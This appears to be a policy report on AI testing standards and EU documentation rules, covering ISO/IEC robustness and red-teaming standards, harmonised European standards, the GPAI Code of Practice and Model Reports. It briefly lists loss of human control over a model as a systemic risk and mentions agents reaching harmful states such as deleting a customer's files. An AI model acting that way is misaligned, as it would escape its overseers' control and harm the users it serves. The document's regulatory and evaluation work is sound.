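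ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026) will revise the technical specification and make it an International Standard. ISO registered the draft on 29 May 2026. The draft adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items without labels) and recommendation. It does not cover generating text or images.

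### Robustness: proofs and tests

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and CEN-CENELEC later adopted it as a European document. The draft of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so the evaluator has to decide which changes to the input matter and how large they may be.

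One property to check is stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes within set limits. For a model f and an input x made up of several numbers, stability within a limit ε means:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no number differs from that in x by more than ε

Suppose a very simple hiring tool rates experience and skills from 0 to 10 and calculates

score = 0.4 × experience + 0.6 × skills

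The tool shortlists anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant rated 6 for experience and 7 for skills scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6. If each rating could be wrong by up to one point, her lowest possible score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6, so the tool would shortlist her in every case. This proves the result for infinitely many combinations of ratings without testing each one. If each rating could be wrong by up to two points, her score could fall to 4.6, below the threshold. Ratings of 4 and 5 are then a counterexample, a permitted change that reverses the decision.

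A real neural network has millions or billions of such weights, with non-linear steps between them. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the series, covers techniques for this harder case. One of them, abstract interpretation, calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output, though it may be wider than necessary. If the whole range lies on one side of the cut-off, the decision is stable. If the range crosses the cut-off, the decision might change, or the range might be too wide. Formal analysis can therefore produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

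With a proof, the firm can state that no change within the limit will alter the decision on this applicant. Other applicants or larger changes require further proofs. Stability also does not show that decisions are correct, since a tool that rejects everyone is perfectly stable, so a robustness result means little without performance figures.

A statistical test supports a weaker statement about a wider range of conditions. If the firm tries 1,000 randomly altered CVs and no recommendation changes, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such alterations would change a recommendation. This holds only for alterations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Someone looking for a weak point may find one that random sampling missed.

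The draft of Part 3 describes two main ways to measure robustness statistically. The evaluator can measure performance under normal and altered conditions and report the drop, or count how often an alteration produces the wrong response. The two can give different impressions. In the CV tool's first test, spelling mistakes and altered layouts lowered its accuracy by three percentage points. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, these changes turned 50 correct recommendations into wrong ones and 20 wrong ones into correct ones. Accuracy would still drop by three points, but the recommendation would change for 70 people, or 7 per cent.

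ISO/IEC is stricter about documentation in this draft than in TS 4213. Before the assessment, the organisation must define and document the conditions in which people will use the system and the kinds of unusual conditions it will test. It must also set a threshold in advance for both ways of measuring and justify its choice in the documentation. This requirement would fill the gap on thresholds in the AI Act file. The organisation must also record how it selected, generated or altered the test data, including any automated tools it used.

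The standard distinguishes unusual conditions within a system's intended use from conditions outside it. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, background noise falls within the intended use and Austrian German falls outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect in Austria, but it doesn't make the system suitable for use there. The evaluator must test disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, since a system may cope with noise or a poor microphone alone but not with both together.

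The draft also requires the organisation to regularly collect representative data while the system is in use and check them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. The organisation should also check whether moving the network to hardware with less precise arithmetic has made it less robust. These provisions may change before publication.

### Software testing and red-teaming

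The 42119 series applies an older set of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) jointly with the committee for software engineering. Part 2 explains how to use four parts of the 29119 series, which cover testing concepts, processes, documentation and test design, along with a separate standard on reviewing documents and code. It also adds types of test for data quality and for AI models. Evaluators choose tests based on the risks they have identified, and an annex gives an example risk assessment.

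The older series matters for record-keeping because 29119-3 defines the documents that a testing team produces, including a test plan, test case specifications, a test log, incident reports and a completion report. A CV firm that used them would have a dated plan as evidence of when it set its threshold. It would also have a record of any failed run, whereas a report that follows TS 4213 might cover only the final run.

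The other parts are still in development. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026) covers verification and validation analysis, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The first draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and a second reached the formal approval stage in February 2026.

ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) deals with red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing. Its scope covers all types of AI system and includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The project began in April 2025, so developers who publish red-teaming results in 2026 have no finished ISO/IEC document on how to write them up.

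Singapore proposed Part 8, which will cover systems that generate text from a text prompt. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, describes it as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. For now it is a project for a technical specification.

### The 25059 quality model and ISO/IEC 42001

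ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, an organised list of the qualities an AI system can have. It extends an older model for software. It uses the term "functional correctness" for what engineers usually call performance, and it treats robustness as part of reliability. The model gives a team common headings for its quality requirements and test results but does not specify a test or a pass mark. A record that uses only these headings could still leave out the data and the method.

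Like Article 17 of the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation. A company that follows it must keep records of its AI policy, its risk assessments and their results, its assessments of effects on people and society, and the results of its monitoring and internal audits. Under one of the standard's controls, the company defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The company must justify leaving out any control.

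Outside bodies can certify a company against 42001, and ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2024) contains draft rules for those bodies. The certificate covers the company's management system and is not a test result for its products. The CV firm could hold one whether its tool had a recall of 80 or 40 per cent, as long as the firm followed its procedures for measuring recall and dealing with the result.

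### Language models and agents

TS 4213 assumes that each test item has a correct class and that the system chooses from a fixed list. Some tests of language models fit this pattern. For example, a developer might send a chatbot 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones and count a refusal as a positive. If the chatbot refuses 80 of the dangerous requests and 90 of the harmless ones, its figures match those of the CV tool in the second test. A chatbot that never refused anything would have an accuracy of 90 per cent.

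Most language model output cannot be scored so directly, because a question may have many acceptable answers. A person or another model must first mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and the result depends on how reliable the marking is. The advice in TS 4213 on agreement between judges, sample sizes and repeated comparisons is useful here.

The reporting list is less useful. For the language model that completed 74 of 200 hacking tasks, a developer following the list would report where the tasks came from, how it judged success, the hardware and software, and the running time. But the list does not mention the prompts or the number of attempts at each task. The ban on overlap between training and test data is also hard to apply to a model trained on a large part of the public internet, especially for an outside evaluator who cannot see the training data.

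Robustness poses a similar problem, because a limit on how far a number may move is easy to define, but a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse its meaning. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 includes methods that work on text. An evaluator can swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address and check that the output stays the same. The evaluator can also add a positive phrase and check that the system does not become less confident that the text is positive. These tests can also be used on language models if the evaluator can specify the right response in advance.

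In their proposal for ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 8*, SC 42's own experts argue that the existing general testing documents give no specific guidance on assessing text-generating systems, whose output is "less bounded and predictable". They describe current methods as fragmented and report that model developers are among those asking for standardisation. They plan to combine red-teaming with benchmarks, which score a system against targets fixed in advance, and to include guidance on documentation. Another project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the evaluation of language-processing systems more generally.

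Part 8 will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This leaves room for very different uses, but it makes results harder to compare, and comparability is a goal that IMDA and EnterpriseSG emphasise. For example, two developers might each report that their chatbot gave no harmful answers. If one used 50 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of harmful answers could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, whereas with 5,000 prompts the limit would be about 0.06 per cent. Both developers could follow Part 8, but a reader could compare their results only if each reported the number of prompts and how it chose them.

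Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are the hardest case. The draft of Part 3 covers one question about them, whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can reach a particular set of states, such as having deleted a customer's files. The drafters warn that a statistical test can miss some sequences of actions that lead there, and they recommend statistical methods only where the range of possible outputs is small enough and the evaluator tests enough sequences. An agent with only 20 possible actions at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences, and one that writes its own commands has far more.

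Part 7 could help, since it will apply to every type of AI system, and NIST plans to send SC 42 its own draft. When the international network of national AI institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, members were still raising open questions about evaluating agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

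## European harmonised standards for accuracy, robustness and testing

A provider that follows a harmonised European standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, while one that follows an ISO/IEC document still has to show that its system meets the Act. EN 18286, on quality management, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026. The standards that matter most for evaluations, which cover accuracy, robustness, test data and bias, are still in development.

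### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the European Commission specifies the legal requirements that the standards must cover. The Commission sent CEN-CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one based on the final law. The Commission lists ten areas that the requested standards cover: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

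Experts in the JTC 21 committee, who join through their national standards bodies, then write the drafts. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said seven of its officials were observers on the committee, without voting rights. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

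A finished draft, marked "prEN", goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies, which are the members of CEN and CENELEC, then normally hold a formal vote. If they approve the text, CEN-CENELEC publishes it as a European standard (EN).

The standard has no special legal effect at this point. The Commission first assesses it against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible and show compliance in a way that can be objectively verified. A clause that told providers to "test the system adequately" would do badly on both points, because two providers could follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

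If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object after citation, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

EN 18286 went from enquiry to citation in about a year. The enquiry began in late 2025. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales listing for the document, shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and the standard became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

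### What the presumption settles in a dispute

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Without a harmonised standard, the CV-screening firm would have to persuade an authority that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. If the firm follows EN 18286, an authority that disagrees has to show where that system falls short.

EN 18286 changes rather little for test results, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that the standard "changes everything". It supports compliance with Article 17, which concerns the provider's procedures, including those for testing. It does not create a presumption that the tool is accurate enough under Article 15 or that its test data meet Article 10. If an authority objected that the tool rejects 34 per cent of suitable women, the firm could not answer by citing EN 18286.

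An authority can also dispute whether the firm followed the standard. If the firm's procedures require a new test after each retraining but the file contains no report for the latest version, the firm has a problem, however good its procedures are. Even a firm that followed a standard correctly can lose if the authority has evidence that the system does not meet the legal requirement. The presumption also does not decide claims under other laws, such as a rejected applicant's claim for sex discrimination.

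### The drafts and their stages

The draft standard prEN 18229-2 once covered both accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, still titles that draft "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract now describes a standard on transparency. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4 and robustness to a new Part 5. DIN dates the start of both projects to 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

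The table's information on most of the other drafts comes from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The stages of two drafts come from the drafts themselves, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

| Number | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
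| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Submitted to enquiry, draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft of 2026, German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | In development in July 2026 |
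| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

Two further drafts cover human oversight (prEN 18229-3) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282).

The CV firm will probably not learn from the accuracy standard whether 89 per cent is enough. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-backed programme that supports standards experts, describes a document with requirements and guidance on accuracy that is "not specific to any particular sector", so it can hardly set a single pass mark. The standard could still require providers to set a threshold before testing and justify it, as the ISO/IEC draft on statistical robustness does.

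The logging draft gives an idea of how these standards may affect the testing file. It mostly concerns the events a system records in use, but it also has a documentation clause with separate parts for the technical file and the instructions for use. If the accuracy draft has the same structure, it will add detail to the short list in Annex IV and clarify how much of a test result the customer must receive.

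If the accuracy standard takes a year from enquiry to citation, as EN 18286 did, its enquiry must begin around the end of 2026 for the standard to be in place when the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The drafters may be able to reuse text from the old joint draft and could save some months by skipping the formal vote.

### Why Europe did not simply adopt the ISO/IEC standards

European standards bodies prefer to use international standards. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets a European standard refer to an international one or adopt it in full. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, was a candidate for Article 17, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

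ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which the organisation sets itself. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The two can differ, for example if the CV tool overlooks suitable women but employers are happy with the people they hire. The women miss out on jobs, but the firm's sales may be safe. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to assess effects on people and society, but leaves it considerable freedom to decide what to do about them. Under the Act, the firm must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before selling the tool.

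The ISO/IEC documents on measurement have a different weakness. The reporting list in TS 4213 only recommends what to record, so two evaluators can follow it and record different things. This makes it a poor fit for a checklist that rules out arbitrary choices. European drafters can still use the formulas and methods in TS 4213 and add firmer requirements.

### The delay and the fallback

The first request set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The deadline later moved to August 2025, and CEN-CENELEC then postponed adoption to 2026, as the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith reported. Part of the delay arose because JTC 21 began drafting before the law was final. After the decision against ISO/IEC 42001, it also had to write a quality management standard specifically for the Act, and the Commission's 2025 review found problems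 in the other drafts that the experts had to fix. The committee had to agree on all this work by consensus, and CEN-CENELEC says it has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. The committee would then address enquiry comments only in the next version, so a weak testing requirement could be published even if someone had pointed it out during the enquiry.

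The boards aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, after the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August. A month after the boards met, the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and the Digital Omnibus gave the drafters that extra time.

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to issue its own technical requirements, called common specifications, on grounds that include late delivery of the harmonised standards. A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power. It preferred standards that reflect a consensus of industry and society, and suggested filling the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

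Guidance may help providers, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. If neither a standard nor a common specification on accuracy exists by December 2027, the CV firm will have to justify its methods and threshold from the wording of Article 15. Providers of biometric systems would be affected more, because they could not use internal control and would need an outside assessment.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

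In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of rules that affect fundamental rights. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

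The European Commission replied that technical standards need people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Commission has no official figures and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The count also includes "independents", who could include consultants with industry clients, one of the complainant's concerns.

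A headcount is also a poor measure of who has time to draft. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, yet in a presentation to standards officials, ETUC (2026) argued that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Votes go through the 34 national bodies, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one to each. It said its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". EU grants offset some of the cost. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, including AI, and the consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million. Large companies do not control every important post, since Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

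The complainant proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a good argument against banning interested experts, but it does not apply to publishing who employs them. On the question of publication, the Commission cited CEN-CENELEC's status as private organisations and the possible effect on their business model. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. CEN-CENELEC replied that the public enquiry is open to all interested parties and that it had done more than usual to inform the public, including through a website and a newsletter.

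Another problem is that standards bodies sell the finished texts. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure. The Commission must therefore give access to them on request. It interprets the ruling as covering only standards it has cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, the public has been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026 but has no right to the unfinished drafts on accuracy and robustness. Shops still sell EN 18286.

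The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted in April 2026 that the Court did not decide whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it must withhold preparatory documents to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

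The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her suggestions leave CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules in place unless the standards bodies agree to change them.

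## What every provider of a general-purpose model must record in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models must already keep evaluation records, but they have no harmonised standard to follow. They work from the AI Act, and signatories of the Code of Practice also work from the Code. The Act requires little detail about a model's tests unless the model has systemic risk, in which case it requires much more.

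### The file for authorities

The European Commission's current text requires the Article 53 file to describe the testing process, give the evaluation results, and include at least the items in Annex XI.

Section 1 of Annex XI applies to every provider that has to keep the file. The text on the *Annex XI* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, training methods and energy use. The section does not mention scores, and only one item mentions testing. That item requires information on the data used for "training, testing and validation", including where the data came from, how the provider prepared them, the number of data points and their characteristics.

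Article 53 names evaluation results for all providers, and Annex XI sets only a minimum for the file. A provider would therefore have a weak argument for omitting results from an ordinary model's file on the grounds that Annex XI lists them only in Section 2, as additional information for models with systemic risk. A provider that includes results for an ordinary model has no guidance on which tests to report or in how much detail, and the annex requires its items only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

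The Commission can amend the annexes to keep up with technology through delegated acts, which do not require a full new law. It can also prescribe measurement methods so that documentation is comparable and verifiable. The provision on these methods singles out computing power and energy use and does not mention test results.

### What systemic risk adds

Section 2 of Annex XI requires providers to describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. The strategies must include evaluation criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, providers must also describe in detail how they arranged adversarial testing, whether by their own staff or outsiders, and how they adapted the model, for example through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

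*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist for language models, and Annex XI lets a provider describe other methods if it has not used a public one.

To see the difference, suppose a developer gives the same 200 hacking tasks to the two models compared earlier, one with 70 billion parameters, below the computation threshold, and one with 400 billion, above it. The Act requires it to record the following:

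| | Ordinary model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Type, source, preparation, number and main characteristics | The same |
| Results | Named in Article 53, with no minimum detail | Detailed description |
| Evaluation strategy | Not listed | Detailed description |
| Criteria and metrics | Not listed | Required |
| Method for identifying limitations | Not listed | Required |
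| Adversarial testing | Not listed | Required, with a description of how the provider arranged it |
| Prompts, attempts per task and logs | Not listed | Not listed |

For the smaller model, a short description of the tasks and the line "completed 37 per cent of 200 hacking tasks" might be enough. For the larger model, the developer would also have to explain why it chose these tasks, what counted as success, and how it looked for limitations, for example by checking whether the model failed some tasks only because it lacked a suitable tool.

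Even for the larger model, the provider does not have to keep the dated and signed "test logs and all test reports" on file that the Act will require for a CV-screening tool. A detailed description of the evaluation strategy should give the number of attempts per task, but Annex XI does not explicitly require this.

Which of the two columns applies to a model depends heavily on the provider's own estimate of how much computation it used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) summarised an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results.

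The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category even if it is below the threshold, and its criteria include the model's number of users and evaluations of its capabilities. A strong hacking score could therefore help put a smaller model in that category, which gives its developer a reason to test and record no more than required.

### What companies building on the model receive

Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems, such as the recruitment firm with its CV tool, are called downstream providers. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties, though it may protect its trade secrets.

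The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a provider must give a firm that uses its model. This includes the model's intended tasks, its size, the length of text it can handle, and the software and tools needed to use it. The only information the firm receives about testing is the type and source of the data and how the provider prepared it. Annex XII does not require evaluation results, even for a model with systemic risk.

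The general wording of Article 53 may require more than the annex lists, because the firm probably can't understand a model's limitations without any results. For example, the firm could reasonably ask how often the model misreads dates of employment. If the provider refuses, the firm has no list of required results to cite.

### The Transparency chapter and its form

For signatories, the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into three measures. Under Measure 1.1, the provider must document all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form, using the form or another format, by the time it releases the model in the EU. It must update the documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release.

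Under Measure 1.2, the provider publishes contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. It gives downstream providers the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. It must also answer their questions, normally within 14 days, if they need the answers to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The recruitment firm could use this to ask whether the developer had tested the model on identical CVs with men's and women's names. If the developer had run such a test, it would struggle to justify not answering, but the measure does not require it to run one.

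Measure 1.3 requires the provider to check the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended changes. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing any of it.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each field with its intended recipients. These are the fields that concern testing:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
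| Type of data, such as text or images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of data, such as web crawling or users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
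| Methods for detecting unsuitable data sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any evaluation code, training data or other assets made available | Yes | No | Yes |

Providers must report the last of these fields, the number of data points, separately for training, testing and validation. For a test set of 14,600 questions, the AI Office would receive the figure 15,000, while a national authority might receive 10,000. The other fields cover all three kinds of data together. If a provider ticks "web crawling", the reader cannot tell whether the training data, the test data or both came from the web, which matters for judging whether the two might overlap.

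The form has no field for the results of capability or safety tests, so a provider can complete it without reporting how often the model gives wrong answers. The field on bias concerns only the training data. The word "benchmarked" refers to the amount of computation the model needs to produce its output. The provider must explain how it measured that amount, as well as the energy and computation used in training.

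A signatory that has filled in every field of the form should still have its evaluation results ready, because following the Code does not prove compliance and the AI Office can request information that the form does not cover.

The Code's safety chapter covers the additional information for models with systemic risk. Under Measure 10.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including strategies and results, for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk assessment and justify their choice of methods. They can keep this supporting material in different places and compile it when the Office asks. These records are separate from the Model Report.

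### How requests from authorities work

Each request from an authority must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work at the time.

Article 53 names both the AI Office and national authorities as recipients of the file. Under the Code, national authorities send their requests through the AI Office. If an Irish authority were investigating the recruitment firm's CV tool and needed information about the underlying model, it would ask the AI Office, which would ask the model's developer. The Irish authority would then see the items marked for national authorities. For a model with systemic risk, the Act also includes detailed evaluation results in the file, but Measure 10.1 of the Code mentions only the AI Office, so the Code gives national authorities no comparable route to those results.

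### Open-source and modified models

Open-source models are exempt from the file and from the duty to inform downstream providers only if their licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute them. A downloadable model whose licence forbids redistribution therefore does not qualify. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the exemption. They are not binding, but the AI Office bases its enforcement on them. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the exemption applies only if the provider does not monetise the model.

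Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but they do not have to publish or even record test results. The argument for the exemption is that anyone can download the model and test it, though outsiders may not be able to tell whether the test questions were in the training data, and small firms may lack the money or skill to run good tests.

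The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer in the earlier example would not need to keep a file for its 70-billion-parameter model if it released the model under a suitable free licence. If it released the 400-billion-parameter model on the same terms, it would still need the full file, including everything in Section 2 of Annex XI.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. CADE reports that a key criterion in the guidelines is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a recruitment firm would need to adapt it to CVs. Under the Code, a company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its modification.

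### Who has signed, and what signing changes

The Commission has found the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance. The Commission also promises them a lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty. On a question-and-answer page, it adds that the AI Office will assume good faith and help signatories adhere to the Code. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. If the Commission fines a provider, it takes commitments under the Code into account, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the drafters' policy choices.

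In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code:

- **Large technology companies and leading model developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

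xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. Mondaq quotes Joel Kaplan, who heads Meta's international affairs, as writing in July 2025 that the company "won't be signing". The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent.

The list had 28 names in April 2026. Eight of those, none of them a leading model developer, are no longer on it, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta has since joined.

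### Showing compliance without the Code

The Act doesn't specify how providers that don't follow the Code must show that they comply by other means. The Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the law. It suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code.

Such an analysis would go through the Code measure by measure. For the 14-day limit on answering downstream providers, a company might say that it takes 30 days but publishes enough test results to make most questions unnecessary. For the Model Documentation Form, it might submit its own file and show where each item appears. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. These companies may also receive more requests for information, and for access to their models so that the Commission can evaluate them.

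The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, concludes from the requests that the Office expects providers to have already drafted their documentation, and either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

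## The Model Report: what the EU's AI Office receives

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report contains the test results, an account of how the provider obtained them, and the provider's reasons for considering the model safe enough to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of the testing and security the EU expects from developers of advanced models.

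The European Commission publishes the chapter with the rest of the Code. The chapter's ten commitments cover a provider's whole process for managing systemic risk, and Commitment 7 deals with the Model Report.

### From risk assessment to release

In the earlier example, a developer gave 200 hacking tasks to two models, and the smaller model completed 74. Suppose the larger one, with 400 billion parameters, completes 110, or 55 per cent. It is the developer's first model above the computation threshold, and the developer plans to release it in the EU on 1 March 2027.

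The developer first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The Framework defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which the developer will add safeguards. The chapter, as the European Commission published it in July 2025, requires tiers to be measurable and at least one to be above the level the model has reached. For hacking, the developer might set a tier at solving 70 per cent of the tasks and commit to selling only to vetted customers once a model reaches it.

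During training, the developer runs light, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. Before release it must carry out a full risk assessment. This always covers four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

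The developer must also look for other risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

The developer's calendar might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
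|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer notifies the Commission that the model will exceed the threshold |
| 1 February | Deadline for approving the Framework internally, four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 February | Latest date for giving the AI Office the Framework, if the developer approved it on 1 February |
| 1 March | Release in the EU. The Model Report is due |
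| 22 March | Latest date for the full Model Report if the 15-day delay applies |
| 1 September | First six-month update due, if the Model Report arrived on 1 March |

The AI Office does not approve the model, and the developer may deliver the Model Report on the day of release. Officials may therefore start reading it after customers have started using the model.

The developer may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must include the justification for releasing the model and any developments that change the wider risk picture. It can omit the detailed test results, so the Office may have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

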